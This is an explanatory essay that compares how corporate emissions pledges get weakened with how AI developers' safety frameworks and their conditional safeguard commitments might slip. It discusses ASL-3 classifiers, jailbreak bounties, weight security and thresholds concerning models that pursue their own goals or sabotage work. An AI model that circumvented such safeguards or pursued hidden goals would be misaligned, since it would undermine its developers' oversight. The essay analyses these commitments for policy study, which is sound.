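# Why corporate pledges with distant deadlines slip, and what that predicts for AI safety frameworks

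## What companies promise about emissions and about dangerous AI

Companies often promise results years before they have to deliver them. A manufacturer promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. An AI developer promises to add protections to its models once they can help someone build a weapon. A *pledge* is a company's public promise to reach a stated result that no law requires it to reach. A pledge *slips* when the company misses, postpones, weakens or withdraws it, or stops mentioning it.

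Emissions pledges are older and far more numerous than AI safety pledges. Some companies were setting emissions targets in the 1990s, and more than 11,000 have now set them with the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit body that checks companies' targets against climate goals. Many emissions pledges have fallen due, so researchers can count how many companies kept them. The AI pledges date from September 2023, and only about a dozen developers have made them. Does companies' record on emissions pledges help predict what AI developers will do when their own promises become expensive to keep?

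### An emissions target

Northfield is an invented company that makes refrigerators. In 2020 it adds up its emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. It sorts these emissions into three *scopes*, following the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, the usual rulebook for corporate carbon accounts. The definitions in the table come from the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*, and the tonnages are invented.

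| Scope | What it covers | At Northfield | Tonnes in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions from operations the company owns or controls | Gas burned in its factories, fuel for its vans | 40,000 |
| 2 | Emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys | Power for its assembly lines | 60,000 |
| 3 | All other indirect emissions in its value chain, from suppliers to customers | Making the steel it buys; generating the electricity its refrigerators use in people's kitchens | 900,000 |

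Northfield controls its scope 1 emissions and can change its scope 2 emissions by using less power or buying a cleaner supply. Its scope 3 emissions come from other companies, which it can at most influence. Researchers at Georgia Tech report that about half the companies answering an SBTi survey named the complexity of scope 3 as a main obstacle to setting net-zero targets. A target for scopes 1 and 2 alone would leave out nine-tenths of Northfield's emissions, so the choice of scopes matters as much as the percentage cut.

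Suppose Northfield nevertheless starts there, and pledges to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% by 2030, compared with 2020. (According to Georgia Tech, 42% is the least that SBTi accepted for a near-term target over that decade.) 2020 is the *base year*, against which Northfield measures the cut, and 2030 is the *target year*. To meet the pledge, Northfield must reduce these emissions from 100,000 tonnes in 2020 to no more than 58,000 in 2030. If it buys another factory in 2025, it should recalculate the 2020 figure as though it had owned the factory all along. Otherwise the comparison would mix a change in emissions with a change in the size of the company.

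An emissions target for a single year covers only what the company emits in that year. WBCSD, the business council that co-wrote the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, gives the example of a "Company Beta" that promises to cut emissions by 10% between 2000 and 2010. Beta keeps its promise if its 2010 emissions are no more than 90% of the 2000 figure, whatever it emitted in between. Northfield could likewise emit 100,000 tonnes every year through 2029 and still meet its target by dropping to 58,000 in 2030. If it cut emissions by 4,200 tonnes each year instead, it would reach the same level in 2030 but emit 189,000 fewer tonnes in total. A company can promise to limit its total emissions over several years, which would count those extra tonnes, but many choose a single year.

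Northfield's target is *absolute*, meaning that it limits total tonnes emitted. An *intensity* target limits tonnes per unit of something else, such as output or revenue. If Northfield made a million refrigerators in 2020, each one accounted for 100 kilograms of scope 1 and 2 emissions, and a 42% intensity cut would bring that to 58 kilograms. If sales then doubled by 2030, Northfield would meet the intensity target but emit 116,000 tonnes, 16% more than in 2020. An absolute target can be met without cleaner production. If sales fell by half, Northfield would emit 50,000 tonnes and beat its target even if each refrigerator still accounted for 100 kilograms. WBCSD lists both problems and advises companies with intensity targets to report their absolute emissions as well.

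Targets also differ in how far ahead they are set. In SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), a *near-term target* generally runs for five years; older ones, like Northfield's, often run longer. A *net-zero target* must be met by 2050 at the latest and has two parts. The company cuts its emissions in all three scopes to zero, or to the small residue left after it has used every available measure. It then neutralises that residue by removing the same amount of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it durably. For scope 3, SBTi puts the residue at roughly 10% or less, so Northfield might still emit 90,000 tonnes a year in its value chain and have to pay to have the same amount removed. WBCSD says long horizons help companies plan large investments, such as a new plant, but warns that a distant date may encourage a company to keep inefficient equipment running longer.

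### A safety framework

A *safety framework* is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve developers with such a document, including Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

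Anthropic's promise about chemical and biological weapons begins with a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets this threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.

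Before releasing a model, the developer tests whether it has crossed the threshold. A test might give one group of non-specialists the model and another only the internet, set both the same planning task, and have experts compare the plans. The result depends on how well the testers draw out what the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A weak test makes a model look safer than it is, and even a careful test can be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies added these safeguards before anyone had shown that the models were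 dangerous.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Anthropic calls its safeguards for this threshold ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers screen users' questions and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Trusted customers, such as some researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The rest of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifier. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, and only after they stated a reason and got approval.

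A model may be ready before its safeguards are. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards once those safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. A separate clause covered safeguards that the company could not put in place at once. Anthropic had also made a *pause commitment*, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required protections before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 but kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were already running.

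Most such promises remain voluntary, but California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Dated and conditional promises

A *dated promise* falls due on a calendar date, as in "by 2030, our emissions will be no more than 58,000 tonnes". A *conditional promise*, which AI policy writers also call an if-then commitment, falls due when a stated event occurs, as in "if a model can significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon, we will have these safeguards in place before we release it".

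Most climate pledges have deadlines, while the central promises in AI safety frameworks are mostly conditional, but each industry also makes some promises of the other kind. In one of the early climate targets that WBCSD collected, the aluminium producer Alcoa promised to cut its emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2010, and by 50% if a new smelting technology succeeded. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It therefore takes some care to tell whether a difference between the climate record and the AI record comes from the industry or from the form of the promise.

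It is tempting to think that a conditional promise has no deadline. It has one, but nobody knows when it is. Let *D* be the date on which a dated promise falls due. The company fixes *D* when it makes the promise. For a conditional promise, let *c*(*t*) be the ability of the developer's best model at time *t*, and *c*\* the threshold. The promise falls due at

*T* = the earliest time *t* at which *c*(*t*) ≥ *c*\*.

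If the safeguards take *L* months to build, the developer must start work by *T* − *L*. The developer has to forecast that date, whereas Northfield's managers can find their equivalent, *D* − *L*, on a calendar.

The forecast can easily fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer's best model scores 20 on a test of dangerous knowledge on 1 January and 35 on 1 July, and the threshold is 50. At that rate, a model will cross the threshold the following January. If the safeguards take nine months to build, work on them should have begun in April, three months before the July score came in. If the developer's researchers find a better training method in July and progress doubles in speed, a model will cross the threshold in October, and work should have begun on 1 January, when the best model scored only 20. A developer that waits for a clear trend in the scores will start too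 late, so the promise is safe only if the developer starts building safeguards before the trend is clear.

In this example the developer brought the deadline forward by doing its ordinary work well. Northfield's deadline stays at 2030 whatever the company does, but each improvement to an AI model may shorten the time before a promise falls due. Reaching one threshold could also speed up progress towards the others. Anthropic has a further threshold for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and says it watches for this ability partly because it could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly.

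Anthropic's own records show it approaching a deadline of this kind. Until February 2026 its policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it issued a rewritten policy without that threshold.

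The two forms also differ in who decides when a promise falls due. Northfield's deadline is a fixed date, but an AI developer runs the test and judges whether the triggering event has occurred, and it has a reason to find that it has not. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy, arguing that burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Anyone with Northfield's accounts can compare them with 58,000 tonnes, but outsiders have little to check a developer's judgement against. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, every developer got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

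Whether the record of climate pledges helps predict what AI developers will do depends largely on why pledges slip. Companies may weaken them when the expense of keeping them is near. If so, AI developers would probably weaken their own promises as their models approach the thresholds, whether or not those promises have deadlines. Alternatively, pledges may slip because their deadlines are so distant that the people who make them never expect to answer for them. The climate record would then be a poor guide to AI promises that may fall due within months, while the same executives are still in charge.

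## The ways a pledge can be weakened

Companies seldom say that they are weakening a pledge. Coca-Cola "evolved" its packaging goals in 2024, PepsiCo "refined" its climate goals in 2025, and the oil companies bp and Shell have "retired" some of theirs. These words cover several different changes, which the table applies to Northfield's pledge of a 42% cut, to 58,000 tonnes, by 2030.

| Form of slipping | What Northfield does |
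|---|---|
| Missing | Keeps the pledge as written, but emits 70,000 tonnes in 2030 |
| Postponing | Promises the same 42% cut by 2035 |
| Lowering | Promises a 30% cut by 2030 |
| Redefining | Still promises 42% by 2030, but stops counting its vans or picks a base year with higher emissions |
| Making conditional | Promises 42% by 2030 if the government subsidises clean power |
| Withdrawing | Announces that it no longer has a 2030 target |
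| Ceasing to mention | Announces nothing and stops reporting on the target |

A company can miss a pledge only once the deadline arrives, but it can weaken the pledge in the other ways years earlier. The original deadline then passes with no target left to miss, so counting only missed targets understates how often pledges slip.

### Missing and postponing

The chocolate industry has missed and postponed the same promise for two decades. In September 2001, with the US Congress considering a labelling law, the industry's trade associations signed the Harkin–Engel Protocol, named after the two legislators who negotiated it. They promised that by 1 July 2005 the industry would have a system for certifying that cocoa came from farms free of the worst forms of child labour, such as trafficking and dangerous work. The industry missed that deadline and agreed with the legislators on a new one of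 July 2008, by which the system had to cover only half the cocoa-growing areas of Ivory Coast and Ghana. In 2008 they moved the deadline for full coverage to the end of 2010, so someone who looked up the current promise in 2009 would have found nothing overdue. In 2010 they changed the promise itself to a 70% reduction in the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa industries by 2020, and the industry missed that deadline too.

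In 2021, PepsiCo was aiming for net-zero emissions by 2040. On 22 May 2025, 15 years before that deadline, PepsiCo (2025) announced a "shift to net zero emissions goal by 2050", and the trade magazine Food Engineering reported both dates. PepsiCo could now still be emitting heavily in 2040 without missing any target it has at that time.

### Lowering

In August 2020 bp announced that it would cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. Its *Form 6-K* (2020), a filing with the US financial regulator, describes a fall from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019 to around 1.5 million. In February 2023 bp (2023) raised the 2030 target to around 2.0 million, a cut of about 25%. Two years later, in *Growing shareholder value* (2025), bp promised investors that production would grow to 2.3–2.5 million in 2030. bp had produced 2.36 million in 2024, as Argus Media's *BP raises oil and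 gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) points out, so the new goal leaves little room for growth, but it is also only 4–12% below 2019 production.

bp's 40% production cut was arguably an expectation rather than a pledge. Further down in the 2020 announcement, bp wrote that production "is expected to reduce", and by 2023 it was calling the figure its "previous expectation". But alongside that figure bp had set an explicit aim to cut emissions from burning the oil and gas it produces by 35–40% by 2030, and it lowered that aim to 20–30% on the same day in 2023.

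*Our net zero ambition and aims* (2025) records that bp raised another of its aims, the 2030 cut in emissions from its own operations, from 30–35% to 50% in February 2022, then lowered it to 45–50% in February 2025. The new aim is still well above the one set in 2020. By February 2025, bp had already cut these emissions by about 38%, nearly twice the 20% it had promised for that year.

A company can lower a target by replacing a single number with a range that includes the old number. Shell had aimed to cut the net carbon intensity of its energy products, meaning the emissions for each unit of energy it sells, by 20% between 2016 and 2030. Shell's *Energy Transition Strategy 2024*, published in March 2024, gives the target as 15–20%. According to Carbon Brief's *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*, the original target meant going from 79 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent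 per megajoule to 63. Under the new range, Shell can meet its target by reaching 67 grams.

Coca-Cola lowered a goal and postponed its deadline at the same time. In 2018 it promised to use at least 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030. Its announcement *The Coca‑Cola Company Evolves Voluntary Environmental Goals* (2024), dated 2 December 2024, gives the goal as to "use 35% to 40% recycled material in primary packaging" by 2035. Together, the changes cut the required pace by at least two-thirds, though neither looks drastic alone. The company had reached 27% in 2023, according to Ingredients Network's *Coca-Cola waters down environmental targets on packaging, sustainable sourcing* (2024). From there, it would have had to add 3.3 percentage points a year to meet the old goal, but needs only 0.7 to 1.1 points a year to meet the new one.

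### Redefining what counts

A company can also leave both the percentage and the date alone and change what they apply to. Suppose it emitted 100 tonnes in its base year and promised to cut that by 50%, so that it may emit 50 tonnes in the target year. It then moves the base to a later year, in which it emitted 120 tonnes. It still promises a 50% cut, but may now emit 60 tonnes, which is only 40% less than the original 100. In general, a company that promises to cut a share *p* of its emissions, and moves its base from *B* to *B′*, has promised a cut on the old base of

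1 − (1 − *p*) × *B′*/*B*.

If a company pledges to halve its emissions from 100 tonnes, it can weaken the pledge by moving the base year to one in which it emitted 120 tonnes. Halving emissions from the new base is only a 40% cut from the old one (1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4). To keep its original limit of 50 tonnes, the company would have to promise a cut of about 58% from the new base. If emissions had doubled by the new base year, a promise to halve them would require no cut from the old base.

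The choice of base year matters just as much when a company sets its first target. The fast-fashion company Shein had grown so quickly that its 2030 target would let it more than double its emissions from 2021 levels, according to the NewClimate Institute (2025). SBTi approved the target in May 2025.

Accounting rules can also change the result. In 2024 Shell set a new ambition to cut customers' emissions from using its oil products by 15–20% between 2021 and 2030, and by 2023 it had achieved 9%. Shell says this ambition amounts to a cut of more than 40% from 2016. But about 8 percentage points of that cut, or about a fifth, come from classifying more of its contracts as held for trading. This changed the volumes Shell reports from 2020 onwards without requiring anyone to burn less oil.

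bp's most consequential change of this kind concerned its products. In February 2020 it aimed to reach net zero "on an absolute basis" for the carbon in the oil and gas it produces, and to halve the carbon intensity of what it sells by 2050. In 2022 it raised the second aim to net zero. In February 2025 it dropped the absolute aim and kept the one for "the average lifecycle carbon intensity of the energy products we sell". Its 2030 aim for that average is a cut of 8–10%, down from 15–20%. Like Northfield with an intensity target, bp could meet this aim without selling less oil if it also sold more low-carbon energy.

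Companies can also narrow a goal by leaving out parts of the business. Coca-Cola's new emissions goal excludes businesses the company has acquired, including the coffee chain Costa and the drinks maker innocent, though Coca-Cola says it expects to prepare them for inclusion over time.

### Adding a condition

In February 2020 bp aimed to be "net zero across our entire operations on an absolute basis by 2050". Since February 2025 it has aimed for net zero in operations it controls by 2050, "enabled by supportive government policies". The date and the number are unchanged, but bp does not say which policies it needs. In 2050 it could therefore miss the target and blame governments, and nobody could show that the condition had been met. Alcoa promised a deeper cut if its new smelting technology succeeded, which was a condition outsiders could at least investigate.

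The conditions in AI safety frameworks work the other way round: they give the developer a duty, whereas this one gives bp an excuse.

Shell attached a more specific condition to its target for routine flaring, the burning of gas that an oil producer cannot use or put back into the well. In 2021 it moved its deadline for ending the practice from 2030 to 2025. By March 2024 the 2025 target was "subject to the completion of the sale" of SPDC, a Nigerian subsidiary. Around half of all flaring at Shell's oil and gas facilities in 2023 took place at assets run by SPDC and another Nigerian company in the group. Selling SPDC removes the subsidiary's flaring from Shell's figures, even if the buyers continue it.

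### Withdrawing a pledge, or no longer mentioning it

Shell promised in 2021 to cut its net carbon intensity by 45% by 2035. In March 2024 it wrote that it had "chosen to retire our 2035 target", citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. That left it with no intensity target between 2030 and 2050. The withdrawal was public but not prominent, as the press release opened with progress on operational emissions and the new ambition for oil products (Shell, 2024). A standard-setter can also end a company's commitment, as SBTi has done with companies that promised to submit targets and never did.

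Coca-Cola's December 2024 announcement openly withdrew one pledge and was silent on another. The company said it "will no longer have a voluntary goal on agriculture". In 2022 it had also promised to sell at least 25% of its drinks worldwide in refillable or returnable containers, according to ESG Today's *Coca-Cola Scales Back Sustainable Packaging, Agriculture Goals*. The announcement does not mention the 25% target, but says the company "intends to continue to invest in refillable packaging where infrastructure already exists". Dezeen, citing a Guardian investigation, reports that Coca-Cola had already removed the refillables pledge from its website between 20 November and the start of negotiations in Busan on a plastics treaty.

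A *disappeared target* is one whose outcome the company never reports. In 2017, Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. By then, Finnair had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. In the study that prompted the article, almost a third of firms with 2020 targets never reported their results.

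Finnair might well have met the target. In the foreword to Finnair's *Sustainability Report 2019*, the company's head of sustainability reports that emissions per tonne of paying load carried one kilometre had fallen by 27.4% since 2005, but that figure is not enough to work out the change since 2013. Then the pandemic grounded Finnair's aircraft, and the company reported that its emissions had dropped below the 2025 target in 2020, at what it called "an unacceptable social and economic price". It has since changed its targets again. Finnair's *Our targets and commitments* lists net zero by 2050 and a 34.5% cut in emissions intensity between 2023 and 2033.

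When a company stops mentioning a pledge, outsiders notice only if someone remembers it and looks for it. A missed target is easier to spot because outsiders can compare the result with the promise, and a withdrawal at least comes with an announcement.

### When a revision is justified

A weakened pledge has slipped even if the company had good reason to weaken it. But a company that was correcting a mistake may well keep its next pledge, while one that gives way whenever a pledge becomes expensive probably won't. Four questions help to tell these two kinds of company apart.

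One test of a weakened pledge is whether new information arrived after it was made. Northfield might discover in 2025 that a faulty meter had understated its 2020 emissions, which would mean the 58,000-tonne limit was based on an error. The fact that new boilers cost money would not count as new information, because Northfield knew that when it made the pledge.

When a company cites new information to weaken a pledge, it matters whether the information changed the value of the goal or only its cost. Suppose Northfield learns that leaking refrigerant from its products does far more damage than its factories do. Cutting factory emissions is then a worse use of its money than it had thought. If the price of clean power doubles instead, the cut is worth as much to the climate as before, but Northfield is less willing to pay for it. Other people can't rely much on a pledge that a company keeps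 only while it is cheap. Cost does matter, since at some price the same money would prevent more emissions elsewhere, but a company that argues this way should be willing to spend the money there.

Companies differ in how clearly they show what a pledge used to say. bp is unusually clear. It publishes its current aims in one document with the 2020, 2022 and 2023 versions, and notes the old figures beside the new ones. Readers of AI safety frameworks have not always had that help, because developers have made some changes without listing them.

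The hardest question to answer is whether the company replaced the old pledge with anything equally strict. Companies tend to replace a goal with one in different units, which makes the two hard to compare.

bp had new information when it decided in February 2023 to plan for a 25% cut in production instead of 40%. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, energy prices had soared, and bp's chief executive, Bernard Looney, argued that the world needed energy that was secure and affordable as well as lower in carbon. This is partly an argument about the value of the goal. When supplies are short, oil that bp leaves in the ground may make fuel more expensive for people who can't do without it, or another company may produce it instead. But a shortage in 2023 is a better reason to pump more oil in 2024 than in 2030. bp's other reasons were commercial. It had raised its assumed oil price from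 $60 to $70 a barrel, expected the additional oil and gas projects to earn it $3–4 billion more in 2030, and wanted to keep some fields longer because they were performing better than expected.

The replacement was weaker than the original. bp had raised the aim for its own operations a year before, but those operations emitted about 55 million tonnes in 2019, while the carbon in its oil and gas came to about 361 million. At the midpoint of each range, the tougher operational aim would cut roughly 10 million more tonnes a year by 2030, while the looser production aim would allow about 45 million more. In 2023 bp also promised up to $8 billion of extra investment by 2030 in what it called transition businesses, which include convenience shops as well as bioenergy and hydrogen, and the same amount for oil and gas. Two years later it cut planned investment in the transition businesses by more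 than $5 billion a year. The revision was open and responded to real events, but it fails on strictness, and for 2030 it looks more like a response to profit than to need.

In May 2025 PepsiCo put off its net-zero target by ten years, but it announced the new date openly and gave a specific outside reason. SBTi had issued guidance that treats emissions from forests, land and agriculture separately from those of energy and industry, which matters to a company that buys potatoes and corn. Such guidance affects what a climate goal requires of a company, not just what it costs. PepsiCo also tightened its nearer targets. Food Engineering reports that its 2030 target for scope 3 had been consistent with keeping warming below 2°C, and that the revised targets are in line with 1.5°C and have SBTi's approval. According to Vending Times (2025), PepsiCo also raised its 2030 goal for regenerative farming,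 which aims to restore soil, from 7 million acres to 10 million, having reached 3.5 million by the end of 2024.

This arguably makes up for the lost decade. The later date permits more emissions in the 2040s, which will count as much as emissions now, but PepsiCo replaced a promise that its present managers would probably never have to answer for with stricter ones due in five years. The packaging revision it announced the same day weakened its pledge, and more acres of regenerative farmland do not make up for that. ESG Dive reports that PepsiCo cancelled its target for reusable packaging, citing "external realities" that were holding back progress on its goals.

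## What happened when pledges fell due

The revisions at bp, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola show how companies weaken pledges, but a handful of well-known cases can't show how often this happens. A better way to find out is to track every pledge with the same deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu did this for emissions targets that ended in 2020, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, January 2025). This is the study behind the article about Finnair's disappeared target. Other groups have checked two food pledges, to end deforestation by 2020 and to stop buying eggs from caged hens by 2025.

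### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

The researchers used companies' answers to a yearly questionnaire about their targets and progress from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. They kept only targets that covered more than 80% of the company's base-year emissions in scope 1 or scope 2 and were set for more than three years after the base year. They left out scope 3, which companies measure less consistently. This left 1,041 companies, which together produced about 5% of the world's emissions in 2020. The average target was a 24% cut.

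A target counted as *achieved* if the company told CDP it had met it. It counted as *failed* if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had not met it. It counted as *disappeared* if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before 2021, but kept answering CDP's questionnaire. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report its progress for two years, and leave the target out from 2019 onwards.

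Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8%) failed and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* swaps the first two figures, which makes it look as though most companies failed.

Many of the companies whose targets disappeared were still publishing their emissions, so the researchers could check those with absolute targets, and found that 63.2% would have missed. They couldn't check intensity targets because they didn't know each company's output or revenue. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported missing them.

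Even the figure of 320 disappearances is probably too low. Some companies had more than one target, and the researchers counted a company among the disappearances only if none of its targets had been achieved or had failed. A company that met its scope 2 target and stopped mentioning its scope 1 target therefore counts as a success.

These results can support a fairly optimistic reading. Most companies did what they promised, and of the 721 that reported a result, 88% reported success. The companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that succeeded. The researchers suggest that some of them had replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year.

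However, the study doesn't establish how many companies did so. Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely than successful ones to have been behind schedule in earlier years, which suggests many were avoiding a bad result. And a stricter target for 2030 doesn't show whether the company met the old one.

The successes are self-reported, although the researchers checked that companies claiming success had cut emissions more than those admitting failure. The pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020, including Finnair's, and probably helped some meet targets they would otherwise have missed. But it explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

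The researchers found no association between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it. Industry mattered more. Health care, finance, property and information technology companies, which emit relatively little, had the highest success rates, and materials and energy companies had the lowest. Only two energy companies reported failing, but around 39% of their industry's targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry, so counting only reported failures would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

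### Disclosure laws and press attention

Some countries require companies to publish environmental information. One would expect fewer targets to disappear there, but more did.

| Where the company is based | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (750 companies) | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| Countries without it (291 companies) | 71% | 7% | 22% |

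Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies in countries with disclosure laws may face more pressure to meet their targets, which would make admitting failure more damaging and dropping a target early more attractive. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may be reporting successes that wouldn't survive closer inspection, in which case the 71% is inflated. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The percentages also aren't adjusted for other differences between the two groups of countries, such as how many heavy emitters each has, which matters because targets disappeared more often in high-emitting industries.

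A law can also require a company to publish its emissions without making it compare them with its past pledges. The researchers could identify so many unreported failures because emissions data were available. They recommend rules that make companies disclose their targets and report progress every year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2024 that covers certain targets, but efforts to rescind it were still under way in 2026.

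Companies with above-median press coverage about greenhouse gases achieved their targets somewhat more often (64% against 58%), and a smaller share of their targets disappeared (30% against 32%). Both failure and disappearance were also less common in countries with a freer press. These differences are modest, and the press may not have caused them, because companies that get a lot of coverage may also be larger and have more staff working on emissions.

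The press hardly ever reported the results, so if it did make a difference, it must have been in some other way. Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, three got any news coverage for it, and none of the 320 disappearances was covered. Journalists seem to have relied on companies to tell them the outcome. Twelve companies issued a press release about how their target turned out, and all 12 had met it and got coverage.

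Companies that had missed their targets were not much more forthcoming in their own publications. The researchers found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies, and 26 of those 78 acknowledged the failure. Only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". A reader would have had to compare the target with the result to notice the failure at the other ten.

### What it cost to miss a target

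Jiang and colleagues looked for four penalties for missing a target: a fall in share price, worse media sentiment, a lower environmental rating, and more environmental proposals from shareholders. On average, they found no significant change in any of these compared with companies that met their targets. The one exception was within the failed group, where companies that missed unambitious targets got significantly lower environmental scores from MSCI, one of the two rating firms in the study.

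Companies' environmental ratings had, however, risen after they announced the targets, and media sentiment about them had improved. The press covered the announcements of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51. A company could therefore get most of the credit for a target when it announced it, and risked little if it later missed it.

The three companies whose failures did reach the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all acknowledged them in their own reports. The failure made the headline for FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and over roughly the next two weeks their shares fell by 4% to 6% relative to what market movements would predict. Both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to show that the headlines caused any of this. If they did, investors penalized companies for admitting failure and spared those that kept quiet.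 FedEx blamed a shortage of low-carbon aviation fuel, and its admission was useful to others because trade publications then took up the problem. Shirley Lu, who co-wrote the study, told Trellis that such lessons are lost when companies "just go dark".

A study of 88 failures could easily miss a small penalty, so finding no significant change does not show that there was none. The test of shareholder proposals covered only US companies, of which just 16 had failed. The researchers' later work shows how much sample size can matter. In the first study, they also found no significant share-price response when 90 firms announced targets. When Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) repeated that test in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, using 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023, they found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, or about $24 million for a company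 worth $10 billion.

Share prices fell more for companies with a credible record, such as those that had paid an outside firm to check their emissions figures. Companies whose shares fell more also went on to cut their emissions more, relative to their size. So investors apparently expected the cuts to cost money, and had some idea of who would make them. Targets are therefore close to free publicity only for companies that investors don't believe, which get the better ratings without losing much market value when they make the promise.

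### Targets due in 2030

Lu told Trellis "I hope the results would be different" when asked what she would expect from a repeat of the study with targets due in 2025. Targets for 2030 have no results yet, but two studies from 2026 show companies' progress toward them.

The more encouraging analysis is by the accounting and consulting firm PwC and covers 3,547 companies, according to ESG Today's *82% of Companies Maintaining or Accelerating Climate Goals*. In 2025, 23% of companies raised their climate aims, 59% left them unchanged and 18% lowered them. PwC also found that 69% were on track for their scope 1 and 2 targets, up from 65% two years before. It counts a company as on track if its emissions have fallen at least as much as they would have with equal yearly cuts towards the target.

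This is good evidence that companies are not abandoning climate targets en masse, though much of the coverage of bp and Shell, neither of which is typical, might leave that impression. But the same data show enthusiasm cooling. The share of companies raising their aims fell by a third in a year, from about 36% in 2024, while the share lowering them rose slightly, from 16% to 18%. Even 18% is a lot for a single year. If every company had an 18% chance of lowering its aims each year, whatever it had done before, 63% would do so at least once within five years. The true figure will be lower if the same companies keep lowering theirs.

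Jones's *Emission Impossible*, a report from the business research group The Conference Board, found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets had reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. For scope 3 the figure was 62%. In a poll, only 24% of sustainability executives were confident about most of their company's targets, and more than half named capital, cost or return on investment as a likely reason to adjust or delay a target. Jones points out that flat emissions don't prove a company will miss its target, since it may have made its cuts before 2021 or expect them when a new plant opens in 2029.

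The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headlines, because PwC's 69% combines scope 1 with scope 2. Only 46% of companies were on track for scope 1 alone, which makes up more than 80% of the operational emissions in PwC's sample. Companies have done much better on purchased electricity (scope 2), partly because the rules let them choose between two ways of counting its emissions. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* method uses the contracts a company has signed, so a company can report lower emissions by buying renewable energy certificates, without changing the power that reaches its buildings. Between 2021 and 2025, the median S&P 500 company's scope 2 emissions fell by 39% under the location-based method and 59% under the market-based method. Nvidia and T-Mobile reported zero market-based emissions in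 2025 despite substantial location-based emissions.

Companies are therefore keeping up best where they can meet a target by buying clean power, and worst where they have to replace boilers, vehicles and furnaces. The remaining cuts may be harder, because proposed changes to the GHG Protocol would require the clean power companies buy to be generated closer to when and where they use it.

Another reason to expect worse results in 2030 than in 2020 is that the companies with 2020 targets were larger than others reporting to CDP and had better environmental records. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set targets later tended to perform worse. They say this is consistent with companies noticing that nobody was held to account and setting targets they didn't intend to meet.

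### Zero net deforestation by 2020

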